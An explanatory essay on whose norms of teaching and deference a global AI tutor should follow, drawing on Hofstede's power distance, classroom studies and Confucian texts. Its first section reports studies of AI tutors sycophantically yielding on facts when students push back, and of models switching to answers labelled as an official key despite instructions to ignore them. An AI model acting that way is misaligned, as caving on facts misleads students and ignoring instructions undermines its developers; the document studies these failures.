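# Whose norms of teaching and deference should a global AI tutor follow?

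## What does an AI tutor decide when it teaches?

An AI tutor is a language model used to teach. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to write a fitting reply to whatever a person types. The tutor may be a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that a student asks for help with her homework, or a product that a company has instructed or trained to tutor, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) cites surveys in which up to 90% of students use language models for learning. One model may serve students in many countries at once, and those students bring different teaching norms, meaning shared expectations about how teachers and students should behave towards each other. The tutor has to behave in some way towards all of them, which raises the question of whose norms it should follow.

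Before language models, tutoring systems tracked a student's mastery of separate skills, and one of them, AutoTutor, could hold a conversation. They worked, but specialists had to write the subject knowledge, the teaching moves and the feedback by hand. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) explains that developers had to foresee every possible mistake to write a hint for it. Today a single instruction to a language model produces a fluent tutor, according to *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026). This matters for norms as well as cost, because someone wrote down how the older systems should treat a wrong answer, whereas a language model comes with much of that behavior already, and perhaps nobody chose it on purpose.

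### The tutoring loop

In an October 2026 review of research through the end of that August, Adak and colleagues describe tutoring as a loop. The tutor infers what the learner knows, where she has gone wrong, and perhaps whether she is frustrated, then chooses a teaching action based on that estimate. The learner's next message provides new evidence, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a student writes that one half plus one third makes two fifths. She has probably added the numerators and denominators separately. The tutor could tell her so and show the correct method, or it could ask whether two fifths is more or less than one half. If she notices that her total is smaller than one of the numbers she started with, she has found the error herself, and the tutor can move on to common denominators. If she does not notice, her reply shows a more basic misunderstanding of what a fraction is.

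Few systems in the research literature complete this loop. Of the 88 studies that Adak and colleagues coded, 62 had an explicit teaching policy, but only 20 formed an explicit estimate of the learner, and 14 used that estimate to choose the next action. Ten directly measured learning in real students, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. The counts are probably low because the reviewers marked doubtful cases as absent. Even so, most of these designs don't use an explicit estimate of the student to decide how to teach, and any norms in their teaching apply to every student alike.

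### What each choice carries

An AI tutor decides in the sense that it gives one reply when it could have given many others, and the student has to deal with that reply. This does not imply that the tutor deliberates.

A tutor that starts its diagnosis by asking for a student's working assumes that she will show a half-finished attempt to someone who is about to judge it. The tutor also decides when to step in. A human tutor can keep quiet while the student thinks, but existing AI tutors reply at every turn, which, as *DICE* (2026) points out, presumes that the student always needs help.

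A tutor also decides how much help to give. Learning researchers call this the "assistance dilemma", because a student who gets too little help gets stuck, and one who gets too much skips the effort that would have taught her something. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts replies into five levels. From lowest to highest, the tutor gives no real help with the task, prompts the student to try, hints at a relevant idea or at the place of the error, explains an approach that she must still apply, or solves the task outright. Scaffolding usually means temporary help that the tutor withdraws as the student improves, so a scaffolding tutor moves down this scale over time.

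A related choice is whether to ask or tell. In Socratic guidance, the tutor holds back the answer and leads the student to it with questions and hints. In direct explanation, the tutor states the answer or method, usually followed by practice. Socratic guidance makes working out the answer the student's task, while direct explanation makes a clear account something the teacher owes her. A student who expects direct explanation may take a string of questions for evasion. Adak and colleagues note that Socratic tutoring is the best-studied family of methods for AI tutors, but they add that keeping to a style is not evidence that the learner benefits.

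Correction and praise carry expectations too. A tutor can respond to the same error with a flat "no", a question about the third line of the working, or a compliment on the method followed by the correction. The flat "no" is unambiguous, but the gentler responses protect the student's face, their standing in the eyes of others, which open criticism can damage. Praise shows the student what the tutor counts as good work, and praising a bold wrong guess reflects a different view of learning from praising only the right answer.

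Finally, a tutor must decide how to respond when a student disagrees with a correction. Kasneci and Kasneci tested this with 360 common misconceptions in six school and university subjects. In each scripted dialogue, a student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student pushes back, and the researchers score the tutor's second reply. When the student claimed that her notes or her instructor supported her, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave way in 16.8% of dialogues and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 15.3%. Physics had the most failures of this kind. When she in effect asked not to be told that she was wrong, the figures were 18.1% and 8.9%. Giving way like this is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or praise the user at the expense of accuracy. The students were artificial and both models now have successors, so the rates are weak evidence about tutors in general. The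 results do show that an appeal to authority, or a student's feelings about being corrected, can change what a tutor says about the facts.

Deferring to a teacher is sometimes acceptable. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that a student who appeals to her instructor may only want the notation or framing that her course uses, and that harsh correction can put some learners off altogether. They count a reply as a failure only if, after pressure, it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception that it ought to correct, so a reply can be warm and cautious without failing. This definition is workable for facts, but it doesn't settle how a tutor should talk about a teacher who got them wrong.

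### Four norms

Four norms run through these choices, and they can come apart.

An AI tutor decides how much authority to claim, meaning how far it expects students to accept a statement because the tutor made it. Accepting a view or an instruction because of who gives it is called deference. A tutor invites more deference when it states results confidently without giving reasons than when it shows its grounds and suggests a way to check them. Students may also defer more than they realise. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes students who defer to a model's feedback without seeing that the feedback depends on what they wrote earlier.

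The student's licence to question is her freedom to ask why, to admit for the third time that she does not follow, or to dispute what the tutor has told her. The tutor's replies may widen or narrow this freedom, even in a chat window, where every student seems to have it because nobody else is waiting for a turn. In the university course that Lee and colleagues studied, students asked a conceptual question after 40.5% of explanations but after only 26.0% of complete solutions. The data do not establish that the replies caused the difference, because students who wanted to understand may have asked for explanations in the first place.

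How a tutor criticizes is separate from what the criticism says. A tutor can gently make clear that an answer is wrong, but it can also be so gentle that the student never finds out.

Finally, the tutor decides how to treat the student's human teacher. The teacher chose the syllabus, will mark the test and has a relationship with the class that the tutor knows only through the student's messages. When they disagree, the tutor may adopt the teacher's version, contradict it, explain both, or suggest that the student ask the teacher. A tutor that flatly overrules the teacher asks the student to defer less to the teacher and more to the tutor, which may leave her no more independent than before.

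### Where the manner comes from

Three things set how an AI tutor behaves: the model's training, the system instructions, and the student's own requests.

Training is the first and broadest influence on how an AI tutor teaches. After a model has learned from text, companies adjust it towards replies that people prefer, and Kasneci and Kasneci argue that this can reward smooth conversation over correction. Adak and colleagues write that a model trained to be correct will usually give the full answer, while a good tutor often holds it back. Developers can instead train a model to teach, using tutoring dialogues or rewards for good teaching moves, but this has its own risks. In one experiment that the review describes, training on conversations between students and tutors made a model less truthful and worse at reasoning.

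System instructions are text that the company or developer gives the model before the student writes anything. They can change a tutor's manner without retraining. *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025) describes a software engineering tutor that its developers shaped through instructions and selected course material. The tutor asks guiding questions, explains concepts, encourages effort and does not solve tasks outright. Students and teachers liked this restraint, but the study had only 13 participants.

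The student can then ask for something else: a shorter answer, a stricter tone, no more questions.

These layers can conflict, so companies write rules of precedence. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the rules in the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI sets some hard rules that nobody else can override, with extra safeguards for users under 18. Developers can give instructions within those rules, and users can give instructions within the limits developers set. So if a developer tells a tutor to withhold solutions, the tutor should withhold them even when a student pleads for one. Everything else is a default, which the tutor follows unless told otherwise. Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model may adjust its tone to cues in the conversation, but it should depart from truthfulness and objectivity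 only on an explicit instruction.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the order of precedence stayed fundamentally the same, but that the company dropped most of its detailed guidance on style. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to what people prefer, but the model should not adopt a perspective merely because the user seems to want to hear it. A tutor following this guidance would adapt how gently it corrects a student, but not its judgment of whether the answer is wrong. OpenAI also concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

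### Why "no norms" is not a setting

A model given no teaching instructions can still favor telling students what to do over asking them to try. Lee and colleagues studied an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025, where 203 students could use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, while they worked on programming assignments. The model's only system instruction was "You are a helpful assistant." Of its 14,637 replies, 55.2% solved the task, 40.3% explained how to solve it, 2.0% prompted the student to try, and 0.3% gave hints.

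The study covered one course and one model, which is now old, and a model will naturally answer a request for code with code. Another model might well ask students more questions, but that would also be a default. The figures also don't show that telling students so much did harm. The level of help added almost nothing to predictions of exam scores, though the study had so few low-help replies that it could hardly have detected an effect.

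A model can also come with attitudes to teachers. *GradeTrap*, a 2026 study of models that read images, put a conflicting answer next to a student's and changed only the heading above the conflicting answer. The models mostly kept to their own answer when the heading labelled the conflicting one as a student's. They switched more often when it was labelled as a teacher's review, and most often when it was labelled as the official key, even though the instructions told them to ignore that source.

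A tutor that leaves everything to the student is still following a contested norm, since it puts her wishes ahead of those of her school and her parents. Staying silent about a teacher's mistake is also a choice, because it lets the mistake stand. OpenAI acknowledges the general point when it describes what counts as helpful as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making".

A default imposes less on a student than a fixed rule does, because she can change it. If the developer allows it, she can turn off a tutor's habit of asking questions with a one-sentence request. But she has to know that she can, and a student who has learned not to make demands of a teacher is probably the least likely to try. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) observes that there is little systematic research on which educational values language models carry. The people who deploy a tutor may therefore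 not know which values they have left in place.

### The falling ball

A hypothetical case involves all four norms. The evening before a physics test, a 15-year-old tells an AI tutor that her teacher says a heavier ball lands first even in a vacuum. She wants only the answer to write on the test.

The claim is false. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier ball, but the ball also needs more force to gain speed at the same rate, and both increase in proportion to mass. A force of *mg* on a mass *m* gives an acceleration of *g*, whatever the mass, so two balls dropped at the same time from the same height in a vacuum land together. In air, the heavier of two balls of the same size does land first, because drag slows the lighter one more. The teacher has applied something true of ordinary falling to a case where there is no air.

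The tutor's own authority is at stake because it disagrees with the student's teacher. It could simply assert the right answer, or give the short argument above and let her judge, although she hasn't asked for an argument. Her licence to question is at issue if the tutor encourages her to raise the point in class, since it doesn't know what trouble that would cause her there. The manner of criticism matters even though the teacher is absent, because a blunt correction could embarrass the student, who believed him, and she may repeat it to him word for word. The tutor must also take some stance towards the teacher, who will mark the test. She may lose the mark if she gives the correct answer, but to give the answer he expects she would have to write something untrue.

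The tutor has only her account to go on. The teacher may have been talking about balls falling through air.

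## How far do countries differ in the authority they give teachers?

An AI tutor might use the physics student's country to guess how she would react if it corrected her teacher. The guess would be easy to make, because companies can usually tell which country a user is in. Its usefulness depends on how much countries differ, on average, in the authority they give teachers, and on how closely individual students follow their country's average.

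### From IBM offices to classrooms

The best-known measure of this kind is power distance, which the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede defined as the extent to which the less powerful members of a society expect and accept unequal power. Hofstede, who ran personnel research for IBM in Europe, based the scores on about 116,000 questionnaires about work, which the company's employees around the world completed between 1967 and 1973. His book *Culture's Consequences* (1980) ranked 40 countries, and he later extended the list to 50 countries and three regions.

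Three questions produce the score. One asks how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers, on a scale from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom). Another describes four types of manager and asks which one the respondent's own boss resembles, and the last asks which type the respondent would prefer. Hofstede combined the answers for each country in a formula:

power distance = 135 − 25 × (average answer on fear) + (percentage with an autocratic or paternalistic boss) − (percentage who would prefer a consultative boss)

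If the average answer on fear in an invented country is 3, half the staff have an autocratic or paternalistic boss, and 60% would prefer a consultative one, the country scores 135 − 75 + 50 − 60 = 50. If the average answer in a second invented country is 2.5, 60% have an autocratic or paternalistic boss, and 45% would prefer a consultative one, the score is 87.5. Fairly modest differences in the answers therefore produce a large difference in the score. Among the real countries, Austria scored 11, Great Britain 35, the United States 40, France 68, Mexico 81 and Malaysia 104.

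Hofstede applied the idea to schools in *Cultural Differences in Teaching and Learning* (1986). He argued that teacher and student are unequal in every society, as boss and subordinate are, so a society's attitude to inequality should show in its classrooms. Where power distance is small, he wrote, teachers expect students to find their own paths, students speak up uninvited and may contradict the teacher, and parents tend to take the student's side in a conflict. Where it is large, students expect the teacher to show them the path, and they wait to be invited before they speak. Nobody contradicts the teacher in public, and parents side with the school. He also contrasted knowledge as impersonal truth, which any competent person can supply, with knowledge as wisdom that a particular teacher passes to the student.

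An AI tutor designed from this list would behave very differently in Austria and in Malaysia. But Hofstede inferred the list from his reading and from his own and others' experience of teaching abroad, and he did not observe a sample of lessons to check it. Whalen (2016), in *The Hofstede Model and National Cultures of Learning*, notes that researchers on teaching across cultures nonetheless often use the model to explain how students behave in different countries.

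### The dispute over the scores

The management scholar Brendan McSweeney published the most cited attack on Hofstede's scores in 2002. He objected to the small size of many samples. Only six countries had more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds of the survey, and Pakistan had 37 in the first. He also objected to drawing conclusions about whole nations from IBM employees. Hofstede had reasoned that IBM employees in the same kind of job share an employer and an occupation, so any remaining differences between countries must come from national culture. McSweeney replied that neither the company nor the occupation is that uniform, and that a small number of IBM employees can represent a country only if one assumes from the start that everyone in it shares one culture.

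Hofstede (2002), in *Dimensions do not exist*, answered that he had measured differences between countries, which required only matched samples. If IBM hired the same unusual sort of person everywhere, the unusualness would cancel out when he compared one country with another. This argument is reasonable, but it fails if the selection differed by country. An IBM employee in Pakistan around 1970 may well have differed more from his compatriots in schooling and income than an IBM employee in Sweden did from his.

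Hofstede's stronger evidence came from outside IBM. In the early 1970s he gave a questionnaire with some of the same questions to 362 managers on courses at a Swiss business school. They came from about 30 countries, worked for employers unrelated to IBM, and answered in English. The main country differences appeared again, which made it unlikely that IBM's culture or the translation of the questions had produced them. By 1980 he had also collected about 90 significant correlations between his country scores and other data, such as income inequality and the share of national budgets that rich countries spent on aid. By 2001 the number had passed 400.

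These correlations make it hard to dismiss the scores as noise, but they help less in deciding what the scores measure. Some are with national wealth, which also affects class sizes, teachers' training and how many children stay in school. Hofstede wrote that the correlations do not establish causes, and that different replications of the survey confirmed different dimensions. He used to begin a course by writing "CULTURE DOESN'T EXIST" on the board, and explained that culture was a construct to keep for as long as it helped to explain and predict behavior.

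In another reply to McSweeney in the same journal, Dermot Williamson defended the use of national scores but accepted several of the warnings. Williamson wrote that readers should not assume that all members of a culture hold the same values, that culture wholly determines what a person does, or that a score is the same thing as the culture it approximates.

The scores may also be out of date, since the original answers are more than 50 years old. Hofstede argued that the dimensions have centuries-old roots. In a recent retest, Jung-Soo Yi surveyed 2,000 members of organizations in Mexico, France, Great Britain and New Zealand and found that the countries' differences in power distance persist. But Yi's respondents, like Hofstede's, were adults describing organizations. By Hofstede's own test of usefulness, the scores have to predict what happens between teachers and students, and checking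 that requires evidence from schools.

### Inside the lessons

Robin Alexander's *Culture and Pedagogy* (2000) is the closest comparison of ordinary lessons in countries with different traditions. Alexander, a British education researcher, studied primary schools in England, France, India, Russia and the American state of Michigan during the 1990s. He interviewed teachers, watched and recorded lessons, and interpreted what he found in light of each country's history and school policy. His sample of schools was far too small to represent five countries, but watching lessons let him see things that a questionnaire misses.

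The Russian lessons are the hardest to place on a single scale of authority. The teacher controlled the lesson tightly, and children followed formal rules about how to sit and answer. But she often questioned one child at length in front of the class, sometimes at the blackboard, until the child had explained the reasoning, and the class worked through mistakes together. English and American teachers were friendlier and less formal. They tended to spread short questions over many children, praise freely, and move on before anyone had said much. Russian children therefore had less choice about what to do and perhaps more obligation to think aloud. Hofstede later estimated Russia's power distance at 93, which fits the formality but gives little reason to expect the long exchanges.

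How much a teacher controls the lesson can vary separately from how much reasoning the teacher demands of students. Alexander's lessons therefore don't support an AI tutor designer in reading a high power distance score as a preference for plain lecturing.

A larger study, *Global Teaching InSights*, filmed lessons instead of relying on one observer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, published it in 2020. It covers about 700 mathematics teachers and 17,500 students in eight countries and economies: Colombia, England, Germany, Mexico, Shanghai, and parts of Chile, Japan and Spain. All the filmed lessons were on quadratic equations, so that differences in subject matter would not be mistaken for differences in culture. Trained raters scored the videos, and the researchers also collected teaching materials, questionnaires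 and students' results before and after the unit.

On the raters' four-point scale, all eight averaged above 3 for classroom management (routines and dealing with disruption) but only around 2 for instruction, which includes the depth of questions and explanations and how far the teacher draws on students' thinking. Social and emotional support fell in between. So orderly classrooms with limited demands on students' reasoning were common in England and Germany as well as in Shanghai and Mexico. If there is a Western style of teaching in which students constantly question and argue, these European schools did not usually teach quadratic equations that way.

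The study's German teachers were volunteers, three of its samples were regional, and mathematics may be the school subject in which lessons differ least. Raters also applied one internationally agreed framework everywhere, which makes the scores comparable but could miss a local form of respect or challenge. The study still gives good reason to doubt that lessons on this topic run very differently from country to country, but it provides much weaker evidence of what students would feel free to tell a teacher who had made a mistake.

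### What teachers and students say

Teachers in different countries describe similar ideals, and few seem to think the teacher should be the sole source of answers. In the 2013 round of the OECD's Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), about 94% of lower secondary teachers across the participating countries agreed that their role was to facilitate students' own inquiry, and about 93% agreed that students should think about solutions to practical problems themselves before the teacher shows them how to solve them.

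Reported practice varied more. In the 2018 round, 58% of teachers in OECD countries said they frequently or always gave tasks that required critical thinking, compared with about 13% in Japan. Japanese teachers may set fewer such tasks, or they may apply a stricter standard when reporting them, and self-reports can't distinguish between the two. Either way, power distance is a poor explanation for the gap, because Japan's score of 54 is in the middle of Hofstede's range.

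In the 2018 TALIS survey, teachers also reported whether they thought society values their profession. About 92% in Vietnam agreed that it does, compared with 58% in Finland, 7% in France and 5% in Slovakia. Finland has a low power distance score and Slovakia has one of the highest Hofstede reported, so the order is nearly the reverse of what one might expect. The question is about esteem, and a teacher can have authority in the classroom without feeling that the public respects her job. People often conflate the two when they say that "teachers are respected" in a country, but these figures suggest that esteem and authority should be considered separately.

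In *Do Asian Students Really Want to Listen and Obey?* (2000), William Littlewood, a specialist in language teaching who worked in Hong Kong, reported on 2,307 students in Brunei, mainland China, Hong Kong, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam, and 349 in Finland, Germany and Spain. The students rated their agreement with three statements: that the teacher's authority should not be questioned, that knowledge is something for the teacher to transmit rather than for the student to discover, and that the teacher rather than the student is responsible for judging how much the student has learned.

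Littlewood found that individuals within each country differed more than the Asian and European countries did from each other. Most of the Asian students did not want to sit and receive knowledge from a teacher they could not question. He concluded that if they do behave that way in class, it is probably more because of the schools and classrooms they have known than because they want to.

The survey measured attitudes with only three statements, and its European group was small. Many respondents were studying English, often at university, so they may have been more open to foreign ideas of teaching than others their age. A student may also sincerely say that teachers can be questioned but never question one. Even so, the survey tests the claim about deference on the students it describes, which the IBM scores do not. It also raises a practical problem, since an AI tutor that copies the local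 classroom might reproduce conditions that its students put up with but never wanted.

### Confucius and Socrates

In *Learning Considered Within a Cultural Context* (2002), the psychologists Roger Tweed and Darrin Lehman used Socrates and Confucius as models of two approaches to learning. In their account, Socrates questions his own and other people's beliefs, values knowledge that a person has worked out for himself, and starts teaching by creating doubt, while Confucius values effort, respect for those who know more, the practical use of knowledge, and reforming one's own conduct. They proposed that these ideals still help explain differences between what they called culturally Western and culturally Chinese students, and they recommended that students learn to use both approaches.

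In Tweed and Lehman's account, a Chinese student first masters the essentials and questions them later, when she knows enough to do it well. They did not say that Chinese students cannot think critically. The difference is partly in when students question, which matters for a tutor that opens every topic by asking a beginner what she thinks.

Jin Li, a psychologist who studies Chinese and American beliefs about learning, objected in *The Core of Confucian Learning* (2003) that this account left out the purpose of learning. For Confucius, she argued, that purpose is *ren*, translated as humaneness or benevolence, and learning is a lifelong effort to become a better person. In her view, the useful knowledge and respectful study that the account emphasizes are means to that end.

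Her objection changes what deference means. Students who regard learning as moral self-improvement have a reason to be humble before a good teacher, because they are trying to become more like him, but they need not think him infallible. This reason applies less obviously to an AI tutor, which may be correct about common denominators but is not an example of how to live well. The same tradition could therefore lead a student to defer a great deal to a human teacher and very little to a chatbot.

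The Confucian texts contain plenty of support for questioning. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings compiled by his followers, Confucius says that in matters of *ren* one should not yield even to one's teacher (15.36). He complains that his favorite student, Yan Hui, is no help to him because he is pleased with everything Confucius says (11.4). He also stops teaching a student who, when shown one corner of a square, does not come back with the other three (7.8), which seems similar to a tutor withholding the answer. Mencius, the most influential of his early successors, said it would be better to have no *Book of Documents*, one of the classics, than to believe everything in it. Nearly two thousand years later, Wang Yangming wrote that if his own mind found a statement wrong, he would not dare to accept it as right even if it came from Confucius.

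Other passages point towards deference. Confucius says that he transmits and does not invent (7.1). He also recalls talking to Yan Hui all day without hearing an objection, as if Hui were stupid, but Hui's conduct afterwards showed that he had understood everything (2.9). On this view, a student who stays silent may still be thinking well.

These passages show that a tutor that invites questions is not imposing something foreign on the Confucian tradition. People within that tradition have disagreed for more than two thousand years about how far a student should defer, and a student in Seoul who wants to argue with her tutor can cite respected authorities from it. But the passages are a poor guide to how students behave today, because anyone can pick sayings to suit either side and most students in Shanghai or Seoul have not formed their habits by reading the *Analects*. Socrates is no better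 as a guide to Western schooling, since his city put him to death for his teaching and the European lessons in the OECD's videos were not long philosophical examinations.

### How well does a country predict a student?

Researchers can measure how closely individuals follow their country's average by dividing up the variance in their answers, a standard measure of spread. One part comes from differences between country averages, and the rest comes from differences among people in the same country. The share between countries ranges from zero, if every country has the same average, to 100%, if everyone within each country gives the same answer.

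Nationality explains only a small share of the variation in people's values. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) quotes Hofstede's own figure for the IBM survey, 4.2% of the variance, and a later recalculation of 2 to 4%. Fischer and Schwartz's *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011) found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. It used three large data sets, each with a different measure of values. One covered students and teachers in 67 countries, and the other two were representative samples from 19 European countries and from 62 countries worldwide. In that research, country explained on average between 2% and 12% of the differences between individuals, according to Hanel, Maio and colleagues' *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (2018).

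*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) gives a newer estimate that covers far more than values. It analysed 243 questions that the World Values Survey put to 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for the most variance in attitudes to sexuality (31%) and religion (26%). For the qualities that people want children to learn, which include independence and obedience, it accounted for less than 10% on average. No question varied more between countries than within them.

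Suppose, then, that countries account for 10% of the variance in how far students think they should defer to a teacher. No one has established this figure for deference to teachers, but it is near the upper end of the estimates for values. If the total variance is 1, then 0.1 is between countries and 0.9 is within them. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is the square root of the variance, so for country averages it is √0.1, or about 0.316.

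If one country's average is one standard deviation above the mean of all countries and another's is one standard deviation below it, their averages differ by 2 × 0.316 = 0.632.

If we pick one student at random from each country and subtract the second student's score from the first's, the difference averages 0.632 over many such pairs. Its variance is the sum of the variances within the two countries, 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, so its standard deviation is √1.8, or about 1.342.

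The first student scores higher whenever this difference is above zero. Zero lies 0.632 ÷ 1.342 = 0.471 standard deviations below the average difference. If scores are normally distributed, about 68% of differences lie above that point. In the other 32% of pairs, the student from the supposedly deferential country is less deferential. A tutor that relied on the national label would therefore put about a third of pairs in the wrong order, compared with half if it guessed at random.

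These two countries are also further apart than most pairs. If two countries are chosen at random, a student from the one with the higher average outscores a student from the other only about 60% of the time. The same method gives these results for other shares of variance, again with one country one standard deviation above the mean and the other one standard deviation below.

| What people answered about | Share of variance between countries | Pairs that the national label orders correctly |
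|---|---|---|
| Values, low end of the range from Fischer and Schwartz | 2% | 58% |
| Hofstede's IBM survey | 4.2% | 62% |
| The worked example | 10% | 68% |
| Values, high end of the range from Fischer and Schwartz | 12% | 70% |
| Religion, in Palikot and colleagues | 26% | 80% |
| Sexuality, in Palikot and colleagues | 31% | 83% |

Similarly, whole populations can overlap substantially even when their averages differ. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared the trust that Americans and Yemenis place in science. Yemenis trusted it more, and the difference was moderate by psychologists' standards and highly statistically significant. Yet the two groups' responses overlapped by 80%. In the worked example, the overlap would be about 74%.

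The calculation also shows how Hofstede and his critics can both be right about the numbers. If we compare the averages of 100 students from each country instead of one student from each, individual differences largely cancel out, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.342 to 0.134, and the first country comes out ahead practically every time. National averages can therefore be stable and correlate with hundreds of other national statistics, yet still be a poor guide to an individual user. Hofstede designed power distance to compare countries. Within a country, people's answers to its three questions barely correlate, so an individual does not have a power distance score in his sense.

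There are good reasons to think that 10% understates the influence of country. People who misread questions or answer carelessly add to the measured variation within their country. If half of that variation were noise, the true share between countries would be 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.45), or about 18%, and ordering pairs of people by nationality would be correct 75% of the time. People may also judge themselves against their neighbors, so that a fairly deferential student in a very deferential place calls herself independent. This would hide real differences between countries, but Fischer and Schwartz tested for the effect and ruled it out as an explanation of their results.

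They also found that only one of the values they studied, conformity, fit the pattern expected of a meaning that members of a culture share. In Schwartz's scheme, conformity includes obedience, politeness and honoring one's elders, so it is closer to deference than any other value on the list. A student's country may well predict her attitude to her teacher better than it predicts her other values.

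People in different countries may also share a value but act on it differently. Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe situations in which particular values mattered to them. The behavior that came to mind differed between countries, though a second study showed that people could usually recognize which value a foreign example stood for. Similarly, students in two countries might care equally about respecting a teacher, but show it in one by keeping quiet and in the other by taking the teacher's argument seriously enough to dispute it. Schools add to such differences, because an exam system or a class of 60 affects every student in it, whatever she values. A tutor may therefore learn more from a student's country about what she is used to than about what she wants, and Littlewood's survey suggests that the two can be quite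 different.

National averages also change over time. Scimex's *Are the world's cultures growing apart?*, a summary of research by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, describes an analysis of 40 values, many of them about openness, obedience and faith, among more than 400,000 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. High-income Western countries grew more distinct from the rest of the world, while countries in the same region grew more alike. These data give designers little reason to expect that differences between students around the world will soon disappear, and a tutor built on scores from around 1970 would miss half a century of change.

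When 10% of the variance in attitudes is between countries, knowing a student's country reduces the typical error in a guess about her attitude by about 5%, from 1 standard deviation to √0.9, or about 0.95. Asking her directly how she likes to learn would reduce the error more if her answer had a correlation of more than about 0.32 with her real attitude, which is a modest requirement for such a question.

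## Why do students in some places ask few questions?

An AI tutor relies on a student speaking up when it asks how she likes to learn or waits for her to say where she is stuck. In some classrooms, students rarely speak up. Whether a tutor should treat their silence as a norm to respect depends on the reason for it. One student may think that questions are rude, while another may fear that her classmates will laugh.

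### What young children ask

Differences in how children ask questions appear before they start school. Gauvain, Munroe and Beebe (2013), in *Children's Questions in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, analysed the speech of 96 children, 24 from each of four communities: Garifuna in Belize, Logoli in Kenya, Newars in Nepal and Samoans in American Samoa. Half of each group were three years old and half were five. In 1978 and 1979, observers sought out each child 30 to 35 times and wrote down the first thing the child said or did to someone else. They collected 2,705 utterances, including 269 questions that sought information.

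These children asked questions about as often as four American children whom other researchers had recorded at home. Questions made up 10.0% of their utterances, compared with 13.3% for the American children, and the difference was not statistically significant. But they mostly wanted to know where someone was, what someone was doing, or whether another child wanted to play. Only 12 of their 269 questions (4.5%) asked for an explanation, typically with "why". The share was about 24% for the American children, and at that rate these 96 children would have asked for about 65 explanations. Seven of the 12 requests came from Newar children, including three from a shopkeeper's three-year-old son who spent his days among customers, and none came from Logoli children.

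The two groups also had different people to ask. The American children were usually alone with their mothers, while the others had about four people around them, often children, and asked a parent only 27% of their 269 questions. Small children usually can't explain much, so this could account for part of the gap. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because only two of the roughly 73 questions they asked a parent were requests for an explanation.

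Gauvain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most mothers in the four communities said that children should be obedient and respectful, and an adult may hear "why?" as a challenge. The children also took part in the household's work from an early age, so they could see how and why things were done. Only the first reason involves deference, and the study can't separate their effects.

The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Four children are a poor sample of the United States, and critics of the original American research thought the children's persistent questioning was typical of better-off families. American "why" questions also often came in chains, each following the mother's last answer, so an observer who records only the first thing a child says will miss most of a chain.

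Setting matters within a country too. In British research that Gauvain and colleagues review, nursery-age girls asked an average of 26 questions an hour at home and far fewer at nursery school. In another study, Mexican American parents welcomed questions about schoolwork but took questions about family routines as defiance.

### Learning by watching and joining in

The American psychologist Barbara Rogoff has spent much of her career studying communities where children learn a great deal without lessons or constant questions. As a graduate student, she asked Maya parents how they taught their children to weave and farm. They answered, "We don't teach them. They learn," according to a University of Helsinki profile (2024).

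Rogoff (2014), in *Learning by Observing and Pitching In to Family and Community Endeavors*, describes a way of learning in which adults include children in family and community activities, and the children watch closely and contribute what they can. She considers it especially common in Indigenous-heritage communities of the Americas. Children there may ask few questions because they can usually get the answer by watching.

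In a 2009 experiment, Maricela Correa-Chávez and Rogoff had an adult show one child how to make a toy while a brother or sister waited nearby. Waiting Guatemalan Maya children from families with little Western schooling paid more attention to their sibling's lesson than European American children did, and later needed less help to make the toy themselves. Students who ask few questions may therefore still be interested in the lesson.

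This way of learning suits weaving better than fractions, because much of the reasoning in fractions is invisible. It also works poorly with a chatbot, because nothing happens in a chat window until the student types. A tutor could approximate it by working through a problem in front of the student and handing over one step at a time.

### Explaining a quiet classroom

Much of the research on silent classrooms concerns East Asian students, often in English lessons. Teachers have long blamed the silence on Confucian respect for authority. Xiaotang Cheng challenged this view in *Asian Students' Reticence Revisited* (2000). *Reticence and willingness to communicate (WTC) of East Asian language learners*, by Shao and Gao, discusses Cheng's paper alongside nine later studies. Cheng argued that the stereotype rested largely on the impressions of a few teachers, many of them outside Asia. He thought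 that silence depended on the situation, and listed causes such as unsuitable teaching methods, weak English, irrelevant or offensive topics, and poor rapport with the teacher. His own evidence was also fairly thin. It came from his teaching, some classroom observation in China and an informal survey. Some of the later studies provide a better test because they show what the same students do when one condition changes.

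Language affects how readily students speak in class. Jane Jackson studied 589 business students at a Hong Kong university and found long silences during discussions in English. Most students said they were more relaxed when they could use Cantonese. Some said they needed time to translate before speaking, and by then the discussion may have moved on.

But language cannot be the whole explanation. In *Reticence in Oral English Classrooms*, Liu (2006) studied university English classes in mainland China. Students at every level said they were willing to speak, yet few responded to the teacher. Most became active in pair work. The country and the language were the same in both situations, but in pairs the students no longer had to speak to the teacher with the whole class listening.

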